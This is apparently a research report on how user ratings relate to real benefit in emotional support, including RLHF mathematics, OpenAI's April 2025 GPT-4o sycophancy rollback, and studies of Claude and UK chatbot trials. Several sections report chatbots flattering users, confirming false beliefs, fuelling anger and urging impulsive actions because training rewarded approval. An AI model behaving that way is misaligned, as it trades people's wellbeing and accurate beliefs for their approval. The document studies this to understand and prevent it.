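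Other trials suggest that this was not limited to one hospital. Small and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which patients also valued a debriefing that did nothing for their psychological problems. Outside childbirth, Zech and colleagues describe a review of six randomised trials of debriefing after trauma, in which two found benefits, two no difference and two some harm. A stricter meta-analysis from 2002 concluded that group debriefing did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress and might make them worse. Yet large majorities of the debriefed victims and emergency workers called it useful.

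A well-liked session might do harm because describing a trauma soon after it happens makes people relive it, and some people may cope better by keeping their distance from the memory for a while. These explanations are reasonable, but they are still guesses, since the trials compared whole groups and did not test why anyone got worse.

### Friends who go over problems together

A single session may be too short to matter, whereas friends can co-ruminate about the same problem for months. Among the 608 schoolchildren in Amanda Rose's *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

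Unhappy children have more problems to discuss, which could itself lead them to co-ruminate, so Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 children over six months in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start later had better friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Boys who co-ruminated more also had better friendships later, without the increase in symptoms. Children who started with more symptoms also came to co-ruminate more.

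Among the girls, co-rumination predicted both better friendships and more distress six months later. If asked, they would probably have rated their friend's support highly, and the rating would have described the friendship accurately. The study did not randomly assign children to co-ruminate, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Because the increase in distress took place over six months, it would be easy to miss after any one conversation. Someone who spends every evening discussing a friend's silence with a sympathetic listener may feel closer to the listener each time but be slightly more miserable after several months.

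### Messages that people like and that help

The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from research on person-centred messages, which acknowledge the recipient's feelings, treat them as legitimate and help the recipient explore them. Researchers place messages on a nine-level scale of person-centredness, divided into three broad bands. Someone might say any of the following to the person whose friend has stopped answering.

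- Low: "It was only a dinner. You're making far too much of this."
- Moderate: "That's a shame. Friendships do change, though."
- High: "It must have hurt to hear about the dinner from someone else. What has been the worst part of these weeks?"

A highly person-centred message comforts the recipient and invites some rethinking, but it needn't endorse their view of who is to blame. According to the theory behind much of this research, people feel better when they come to see their situation differently, and a good listener helps by getting them to talk about their feelings and make sense of them. Comfort and reframing therefore contrast less sharply here than usual, because the recipient does the reframing with the listener's help.

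High and Dillard (2012) combined 23 studies in a meta-analysis. More person-centred messages got better ratings and also had better measured effects. The link with ratings was stronger than the link with measured effects, and the links were weaker in experiments where somebody working for the researchers provided the support in person.

Most of the 23 studies asked people to respond to imagined situations, so some of the measured effects were a kind of prediction. Only two had people discuss their own problems with a provider. In those two, the correlation between how person-centred the messages were and how much people's feelings improved was .25, a modest but real effect.

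Later experiments used a computer program as the provider, so that everyone in a group got the same replies. Rains, Pavlich and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Scope and Theoretical Mechanisms of Person-Centered Social Support*, found in two experiments that distress fell more after highly person-centred replies than after replies low in person-centredness. A follow-up, *Support seeker expectations, support message quality, and supportive interaction processes and outcomes*, allows a direct comparison of ratings with relief.

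In the follow-up, 234 students described a current problem, such as money trouble or a poor grade, to a program called ListenerBot, which asked five questions and gave a fixed reply to each answer. Half of the students got replies that acknowledged their feelings and offered another way to see the situation, while the other half got replies that criticised or denied their feelings. The students rated their distress before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also rated how caring, supportive, comforting, helpful and concerned the program was.

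The students rated the considerate program much more highly, and their distress fell more with it. The kind of reply accounted for about 39% of the variation in ratings but only about 6% of the variation in how much distress changed. Judging the programs by their ratings would therefore greatly exaggerate how much better the considerate one was at relieving distress.

Students who thought better of the program also tended to feel better. A statistical analysis was consistent with good replies relieving distress by making people see the program as caring. But the students reported how they felt and what they thought of the program at the end, so feeling better could equally have made them more generous to the program. The good replies did not lead them to write more about their problems or use more emotional words, which counts against the theory that good support works by getting people to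 talk.

The researchers also told some students beforehand that the program had done badly in about 500 trials, and showed them comments from dissatisfied users. They told others that it had done well. Those who had heard bad things rated the program lower, but the fall in distress did not differ significantly between the two groups. A provider's reputation can change its ratings without a clear change in how much it helps. The difference in ratings seems to have come from the bad reviews, since students who heard praise had no higher expectations than students who had heard nothing.

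ListenerBot was an easy test for ratings because one version was rude. Most people can tell that being told to stop fussing is worse than being taken seriously. But a developer usually has to choose between two considerate replies, where the difference in benefit is smaller and much harder to notice.

In *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021), 281 people rated their distress before and after a conversation with a computerised provider, and after each of its four messages. Distress fell significantly over the whole conversation, both for people who received highly person-centred messages and for those whose messages dismissed their feelings. Further highly person-centred messages kept reducing distress, while further dismissive ones changed it little. A developer who measured distress only before and after the conversation could have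 concluded that dismissing people's feelings helps them.

### Beyond the first conversation

These measurements all end with the conversation. For *Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* (2016), researchers had 255 pairs of people talk in a laboratory and varied how person-centred the provider was. Three weeks later, the recipients evaluated the conversation and the problem they had discussed. Person-centred support had lasting effects when recipients had rated it well at the time, and also when they had rated it poorly but the provider or an outside observer had judged it supportive.

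The first finding supports using ratings, because people's reactions at the time helped predict how they would see things three weeks later. The second is a further sign of invisible support, which the couples research had found less consistently. A good rating was therefore a reasonable sign of lasting benefit, but support that people rated poorly had not necessarily failed. The results also depended on whether the provider was a man or a woman, so the pattern may not hold for every provider, let alone for a chatbot.

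Research on psychotherapy also supports recipients' judgment. In a meta-analysis, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found that clients' and observers' impressions of a therapist's empathy predicted the outcome of therapy better than the therapist's own impression did, and better than tests of how accurately the therapist could read the client. Some of the link between clients' impressions and outcomes may arise because clients who are getting better think more warmly of their therapist.

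However, sounding empathic is not enough to produce the benefit. Therapists often show understanding through empathic reflections, which restate what the client has said or seems to mean. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of reflections, regardless of how well therapists delivered them, and reached the conclusion in the title. Clients who feel understood tend to do well, but therapists can't produce that result just by paraphrasing more often. Training on users' ratings could teach a chatbot to paraphrase without making it any better at the things that make people feel understood over months of therapy.

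Ratings of AI support may also match relief for reasons that won't last. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments with 3,341 people on support after small upsets such as a rude remark. In three of them, people worried less about being judged by an AI than by a human, and this improved their well-being. In the other three, people found the AI more empathic than they had expected, which led them to rate its support as more effective.

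Both effects favoured the AI, so a developer who followed the ratings would also have served people's well-being. But the higher ratings came from low expectations. Once people expect a chatbot to be warm, the same reply may get a lower rating and still spare them the fear of being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk note that their results depend on people's current expectations of AI, and that they measured everything right after the conversation.

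### From a correlation to a choice between two replies

Ratings and benefit are only loosely related. The stronger the correlation, the more often a developer who picks the higher-rated of two replies will also pick the one that helps more.

Suppose that ratings and outcomes have a correlation of r and are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the relation between them is a straight line with random scatter around it. For two replies picked at random, the probability that the higher-rated one also has the better outcome is

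P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, take the difference between the two replies' ratings, X, and the difference between their outcomes, Y, and scale each to have a standard deviation of 1. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is everything that affects the outcome and has nothing to do with the rating. If X and Z are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.

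X changes sign across one line through the centre and Y across another, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first. Choosing by rating gives the wrong reply when the point falls in either of the two wedges where X and Y have opposite signs, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The remaining share is the probability of a correct choice, and it equals the formula above.

| Correlation between rating and outcome | Higher-rated reply is also the better one | Wrong choices per 1,000 pairs |
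|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 468 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 420 |
| 0.35 | 61% | 386 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 333 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 253 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 144 |

The row for 0.35 is only an illustration. The .25 from the two experiments on people's own problems can't replace it, because it relates the type of message to improvement and doesn't involve ratings. A closer figure comes from research on persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and the attitudes it was meant to change. That correlation would give a correct choice about 63% of the time. But the .41 is corrected for measurement error, which real ratings are not, and being persuaded is different from being comforted.

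The higher-rated reply is the more helpful one in 61% of pairs, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves more than a third of pairs ranked the wrong way round. Larger rating gaps are more reliable. With a correlation of 0.35, the figure rises to about 77% when the gap between two replies is twice the standard deviation of such gaps. A developer could therefore train only on pairs with large gaps, but this would discard most of the data.

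More ratings would help if the correlation is low because users are careless or in different moods. Their errors would cancel out, and the average would identify the better reply more often than one person can. But if users consistently reward something other than help, more ratings only measure that other thing more precisely. The Melbourne trial looks like the second case, since 437 women called the debriefing helpful or very helpful, and asking another thousand would probably have produced similar ratings.

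Ratings and relief can correlate across people even if the ratings don't indicate which reply is better, because cheerful people may rate every reply highly and recover quickly from everything. To choose between replies, a developer needs to know whether similar people are better off after the replies they rate higher. This correlation will probably be lower when all the replies are polite and warm than in experiments that included rude ones.

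The formula assumes a straight-line relation, in which a higher rating always means a better expected outcome. This assumption is most doubtful among the highest-rated replies. Benefit might rise with ratings from rude replies to considerate ones, then fall as replies become flattering. The overall correlation could still be positive because of the many ordinary replies, even if the highest-rated ones did harm. Training a chatbot to score as highly as possible pushes it towards those highest-rated replies.

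## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings as a training signal

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update included an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the studies of support between people, ratings only recorded what recipients liked, but training a chatbot on ratings also changes what later users receive. If raters modestly prefer one kind of response, the trained chatbot can end up giving it nearly every time.

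### How ratings change a chatbot's replies

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but nobody can check a reply to a grieving person in the same way.

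Suppose developers show 100 raters two replies to the person whose friend has stopped answering, one comforting and one reframing, and 65 prefer the comforting one. The reward model has to give each reply a score. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

P(comfort preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

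Here g is the comforting reply's score minus the reframing reply's score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. In this case the formula has to give 65%, so

g = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

A real reward model takes both the user's message and the reply as input, and developers fit it to many comparisons at once. It can therefore score replies that nobody has rated.

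Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, so scores of 0.62 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 10.62 and 10. Paired choices therefore can't show that neither reply helped. If the women in the Melbourne trial had compared two styles of debriefing, a reward model could have learned which style they preferred, but not that the sessions did nothing to prevent depression.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. A developer can fit a similar formula to these ratings, in which the score gives the probability of a thumbs-up. Thumbs are easy to collect but harder to interpret than paired choices. In a paired choice, one person compares two answers to the same message, while a thumbs-up may be due to an easy question or the user's good mood. Small differences in approval can still matter. If 85% of one kind of reply and 80% of another get a thumbs-up, their scores differ by about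 0.35, more than half the gap in the comfort example.

In the last step, the training procedure looks for replies with high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps to stop the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets its strength. Let p be the share of comforting replies, and suppose the starting model writes comforting and reframing replies equally often. Training then looks for the p that gives the largest value of

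p·g − β·[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets measures the distance from the starting model and is zero at an even split. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(g/β)

The same rule holds for any number of replies. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the ideal trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability in the starting model times exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimization, a popular method, trains on the choices without a separate reward model but aims for the same result, so developers can't avoid the effect by leaving the reward model out.

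With a gap of 0.62 and β = 0.2, training takes the chatbot from an even split to about 22 comforting replies for every reframing one. About 96% of its replies are then comforting, although only 65% of raters preferred comfort. The table shows the share of comforting replies after training from an even split.

| Raters who prefer comfort | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
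| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. When β is below 1 it exaggerates the split, because training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The result also depends on the starting model; if that model had written reframing replies 90% of the time, 71% of replies would have been comforting after the same training.

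The 35 raters who preferred reframing would now almost never get it. This is less of a problem when the message shows what the person wants. A reward model scores a reply to a particular message, so it can learn that worried people like some reframing and angry people don't, as in the experiments with imagined replies. But if two people write much the same message and want different things, both get the kind of reply the majority prefers.

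The example is simpler than real training in important ways. A chatbot can comfort and reframe in one reply, and the people who imagined getting such replies generally liked them, so training on ratings need not remove reframing. Real training also only approximates the formula, and developers usually combine several signals. The formula exaggerates whatever raters prefer, whether or not it helps them, so the exaggeration can be good. Training on the ratings of ListenerBot, for example, would have made the considerate replies far more common than the rude ones, and the considerate replies did relieve distress better.

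### When raters prefer agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to replies that agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) It proves that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. Under light training, this depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than other replies.

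Because the formula is exponential, heavy training can make agreement more common even if most agreeing replies score badly, as long as a few score very high. A reward model could therefore score flattering replies lower than considerate ones on average and still push a chatbot towards flattery, if a few very flattering replies delighted the raters.

Bias among raters doesn't always have this effect. Raters may slightly prefer agreement in most pairs but firmly reject it in a few, and those few rejections can be enough to make the average score favour correction.

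Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, sometimes with a phrase such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

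So these reward models favoured correction on most questions, and training a chatbot on their scores makes it more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. But raters could look up the answers to these questions. When a user describes a friend's silence, a rater has only the user's side and can't tell whether "she was never a real friend" is a mistake. Reward models may favour agreement more often in such cases, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

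Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, and the writer is the person most likely to share the belief in the message. Someone who is sure that their friend has treated them badly, for example, would have reason to like a reply that agrees. Hired raters would not share that conviction, but they are worse placed to judge whether the reply helped.

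Raters may also favour agreement with beliefs they don't hold because it seems kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another possible bias, from the state raters are in when they judge, and proposes a way to check for it. This bias could matter a great deal for emotional support, where users rate responses while upset.

Some evidence also comes from training a real chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 2. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which training it harder to score well with a preference model, also called a reward model, increased some kinds of sycophancy.

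### Four days in April

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short notice about the rollback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, explains how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with the launch.

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Since launching the model in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such updates, the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

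Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used ChatGPT with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly called it sycophantic. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

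The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them. A good result could mean that the replies were better or that the model had become better at pleasing people. The testers' judgments were not tied to the training signal in this way, which may be why they noticed something the A/B test did not detect.

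OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users, who may have helped cause the problem, also helped alert OpenAI to it over the weekend through their feedback. The company doesn't say whether this feedback was thumbs-down ratings or complaints made elsewhere.

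According to OpenAI, the model was not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Much of this is endorsement in Chi and colleagues' broad sense. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

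### How much of this the ratings caused

OpenAI blamed user feedback more firmly in its short notice than in its longer post. In the notice, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive but insincere as a result. In the longer post, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably made the shift larger. Memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

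A calculation with invented numbers shows how a new signal can do this without being extreme. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced reply 0.5 above an endorsing one, and the thumbs signal scores the endorsing reply 0.62 above the balanced one. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs 10%, the balanced reply comes out 0.39 ahead. With β = 0.2 and an even starting split, about 13% of replies after training would be endorsing. If each signal has half the weight, the endorsing reply comes out 0.06 ahead, and about 57% of replies would be endorsing. The change in weights alone makes endorsing replies the majority, even though their final lead is tiny.

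OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible. But neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the ratings contributed. The ratings may have been the main cause, or almost any new signal might have done similar damage by reducing the weight of the primary one. The posts also give no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became.

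It is unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. OpenAI's short notice describes them as something the company already used to teach its models, while its longer post says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. The incident is good evidence that a model can please users in testing and still be bad enough to withdraw within days, but it is at best suggestive evidence that training on these ratings causes sycophancy.

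### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to the impressions of people who had spent time talking to the model, and in some cases let volunteers try new versions before launch. It also promised to announce smaller updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within about a week of the update's launch, so the posts can't show how well it kept them.

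OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery should do less to raise long-term satisfaction, since people who enjoy a flattering reply may later regret sending the message it encouraged. But long-term satisfaction is still a rating, and people can remain satisfied with support that didn't protect them. In the Melbourne trial, most of the women who were debriefed still called the session helpful six months later, though it had not protected them from depression. Training on outcomes such as later distress would be a larger change.

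### Thumbs on Claude conversations

OpenAI didn't say in its posts which replies users had rewarded. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could leave users with less control over their own lives and divided these into three kinds.

- Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the silent friend has been plotting against them.
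- Conversations that could distort a user's values, for example because Claude declares the friend "toxic" and the user adopts this verdict in place of their own.
- Conversations that could distort a user's actions, for example because Claude writes an angry message that the user sends unchanged and that doesn't reflect what they care about.

To find out how common these were, the researchers had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distortion was rare. Anthropic put it at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. It was also more common when users were more vulnerable, for instance because of a personal crisis or isolation. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs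 of severe vulnerability.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing things. The distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Endorsement would look much like this in a long conversation about a friend's motives.

The ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The approval rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users had noticed and disliked these features, the ratings should have shown it.

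Approval fell well below the baseline, however, when the conversation contained signs that a distortion of values or actions had actually happened. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often recognised such cases from users' expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who say this will rarely give a thumbs-up. Still, it suggests that ratings can reflect some harm if people give them after acting on the advice.

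False beliefs were the exception, because users who seemed to have adopted them, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more approval than the baseline. People can notice that a message they sent has backfired, but someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to think the conversation went badly. So a later rating would probably reveal an angry message sent to the silent friend more readily than a mistaken belief that she had been cruel all along.

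### Reasons for caution about the thumbs data

Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up doesn't show which part they liked. Someone might have appreciated Claude's patience over an hour and paid little attention to its opinion of their partner. Users also saw only one reply to each message, so the ratings can't show whether they would have preferred a more balanced conversation, which a developer needs to know when choosing between two replies.

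Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and are probably more likely to do so when it was especially good or bad. A conversation with the potential for distortion doesn't necessarily harm the user. For example, a person who asks Claude for the exact wording of a difficult message may get something better than they could have written, and be right to approve of it.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so the difference doesn't seem to come from people giving a thumbs-down to code that doesn't work. Timing may explain some of it. Approval rose from about 73% at the end of 2024 to almost 84% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher. Average approval from June to October 2025 was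 about 83%, so timing alone could put their approval rate up to roughly three percentage points above the overall baseline.

The same problem weakens another result in the paper. In months when users rated more conversations about mental health, a larger share of those conversations had potential for distortion (a correlation of .92 over about 14 months). Any two things that rise steadily for a year will be strongly correlated, so this is only weak evidence that people are drawn to such conversations. The researchers also warn that the result has other explanations.

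### What Anthropic's preference model rewarded

Users' approval can harm a chatbot's training only if the reward model shares their taste. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this was true of a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had an AI write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision, that invited a distorting reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them.

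Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 messages, and another AI judged which ones supported distortion. The researchers chose the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of chosen replies that supported distortion barely changed as the sets grew. It should have risen if the preference model tended to score such replies higher than others, or fallen if it tended to score them lower.

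The preference model was therefore better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, since it did not strongly favor distorting replies. This fits OpenAI's claim that its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before the update. But the preference model also did little to discourage distorting replies, so if Claude already gives them to some messages, training with this model probably would not remove them. The test could have missed a modest effect, because the messages were artificial and chosen to be difficult, and the AI judge sometimes classified very similar replies differently.

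Sharma and colleagues give examples in which the preference model gave the higher score to the reply that their judge had classified as distorting. In one, a divorcing father writes that his eight-year-old daughter is crying in her room after throwing her homework and screaming at him, and asks to be told what to do tonight. Both replies sympathise, tell him to go and sit with her and advise against punishing her that evening. The higher-scoring one also tells him to forget the homework for tonight and urges him to find a therapist. The other tells him he knows his daughter better than the AI does, and asks whether connection or boundaries should come first.

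The scores were 1.852 and 1.226. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.63 means that about 65% of raters would choose the more directive reply, almost the same as in the comfort example. With β = 0.2, training would turn an even split between these two replies into about 96 to 4. It is hard to say whether that would be a loss, because the father had asked for a decision and a question about which approach felt truer might have been unhelpful that night.

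## The UK trials: liking an AI and feeling better weeks later

The thumbs ratings on Claude conversations recorded whether users approved, but not how they were doing a month later. Two large randomised trials from 2025, both involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured people's well-being over several weeks as well as their opinions of a chatbot. In one, people liked a warmer chatbot better but were no healthier after a month of using it. In the other, most people followed a chatbot's personal advice but ended up no better off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

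### A chatbot with five levels of warmth

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the final session.

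The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. Its replies ranged from formal and impersonal to warm, with jokes, expressions of feeling, claims to have had experiences of its own and signs of interest in the user.

The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. The model represents the text of a conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of warm and distant replies to compute another list, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. Each participant got one of five versions of the chatbot: full vector added, half added, no change, half subtracted or full vector subtracted.

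Written instructions to the chatbot would have been simpler, but users can undo them. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. The warmth of models following written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of steered models barely changed.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy. Half the participants used a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations.

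### More likeable but no more helpful

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Each week they also rated their attachment to it. The table shows how the two warm versions differed from the two cold ones.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 points |
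| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations |

The differences in helpfulness and in the two kinds of health were not statistically significant.

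People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Slightly more than half of this change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging as they got used to them, and the rest came from people gradually tiring of the warm ones. Developers usually collect ratings of a single reply or conversation, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so they would see something closer to the 11-point lead. Those ratings would correctly show that people prefer the warm versions, but would exaggerate how strong that preference remains over time.

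The version with half the vector added was the most engaging, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with a little over a quarter of the vector added, which is already fairly close to the most appealing level.

A developer would have had a clear reason to make the chatbot warmer if they had asked users how engaging the replies were, but almost none if they had asked how helpful the replies were. The same people gave both ratings for the same conversations, so the difference can't come from who answered or when.

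When the researchers compared topics, helpfulness ratings again matched the health results better than first-session likeability ratings did. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters liked the chatbot 3.9 points more than people who discussed policy, and found it 2.6 points more engaging. But over the month they rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and they ended with slightly worse emotional health. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings, but two comparisons are not much evidence. People may also have rated the policy conversations as helpful just because they learned some facts. And group averages can't show whether the individuals who found the chatbot most helpful also did best.

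The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In separate tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37% at a setting somewhat colder than any in the trial to 89% at one somewhat warmer. People who preferred the warm versions may therefore have been responding partly to agreement. The trial can't separate warmth from agreement, and a version that was warm without being more sycophantic might have had different effects.

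### More attachment without better health

People became more attached to the warm versions. They also relied on these versions a little more, felt more comfortable telling them personal things and were more interested in using AI for companionship in future. Sadness when the week's conversations ended rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. But people felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warm versions.

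At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to the warm versions as to the cold ones, so this behaviour did not clearly match the self-reports.

Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, a pattern found in 23% of participants. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead to one more person showing this pattern. The comparison supports a small effect of warmth, but calling the pattern a sign of dependency may go too far. The main classification was based only on whether each person's ratings were going up or down, so even a slight change could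 put someone in this group.

The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two health scores. Emotional health mostly covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, while social health covered loneliness and contact with others. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out warmth raising or lowering the score by more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Warm conversations did leave people in a slightly better mood, but this advantage shrank over the month.

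All the participants talked to some version of the chatbot, so this result doesn't show that a month of talking to an AI has no effect. For a rough comparison, the researchers used a separate study in which 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered the health questions again about a month later. After adjusting for health at the start, people who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group (by 0.09 standard deviations), while people who had discussed personal matters for a month were no different from that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have spent on something better for them, and may not have harmed them.

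This suggestion is much less certain than the results on warmth. Participants in both studies came from the same pool, but they were not randomly assigned to a month of conversations or a single session. People who sign up for 20 conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, and a month of paid daily activity may itself benefit some of them. The longer trial did randomise whether conversations were emotional or political, but the difference between the two was only 0.06 standard deviations.

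### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal issue related to their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to say whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and to answer questions about their well-being. The trial used the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the sycophantic update.

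Of the people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even among people who described their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice.

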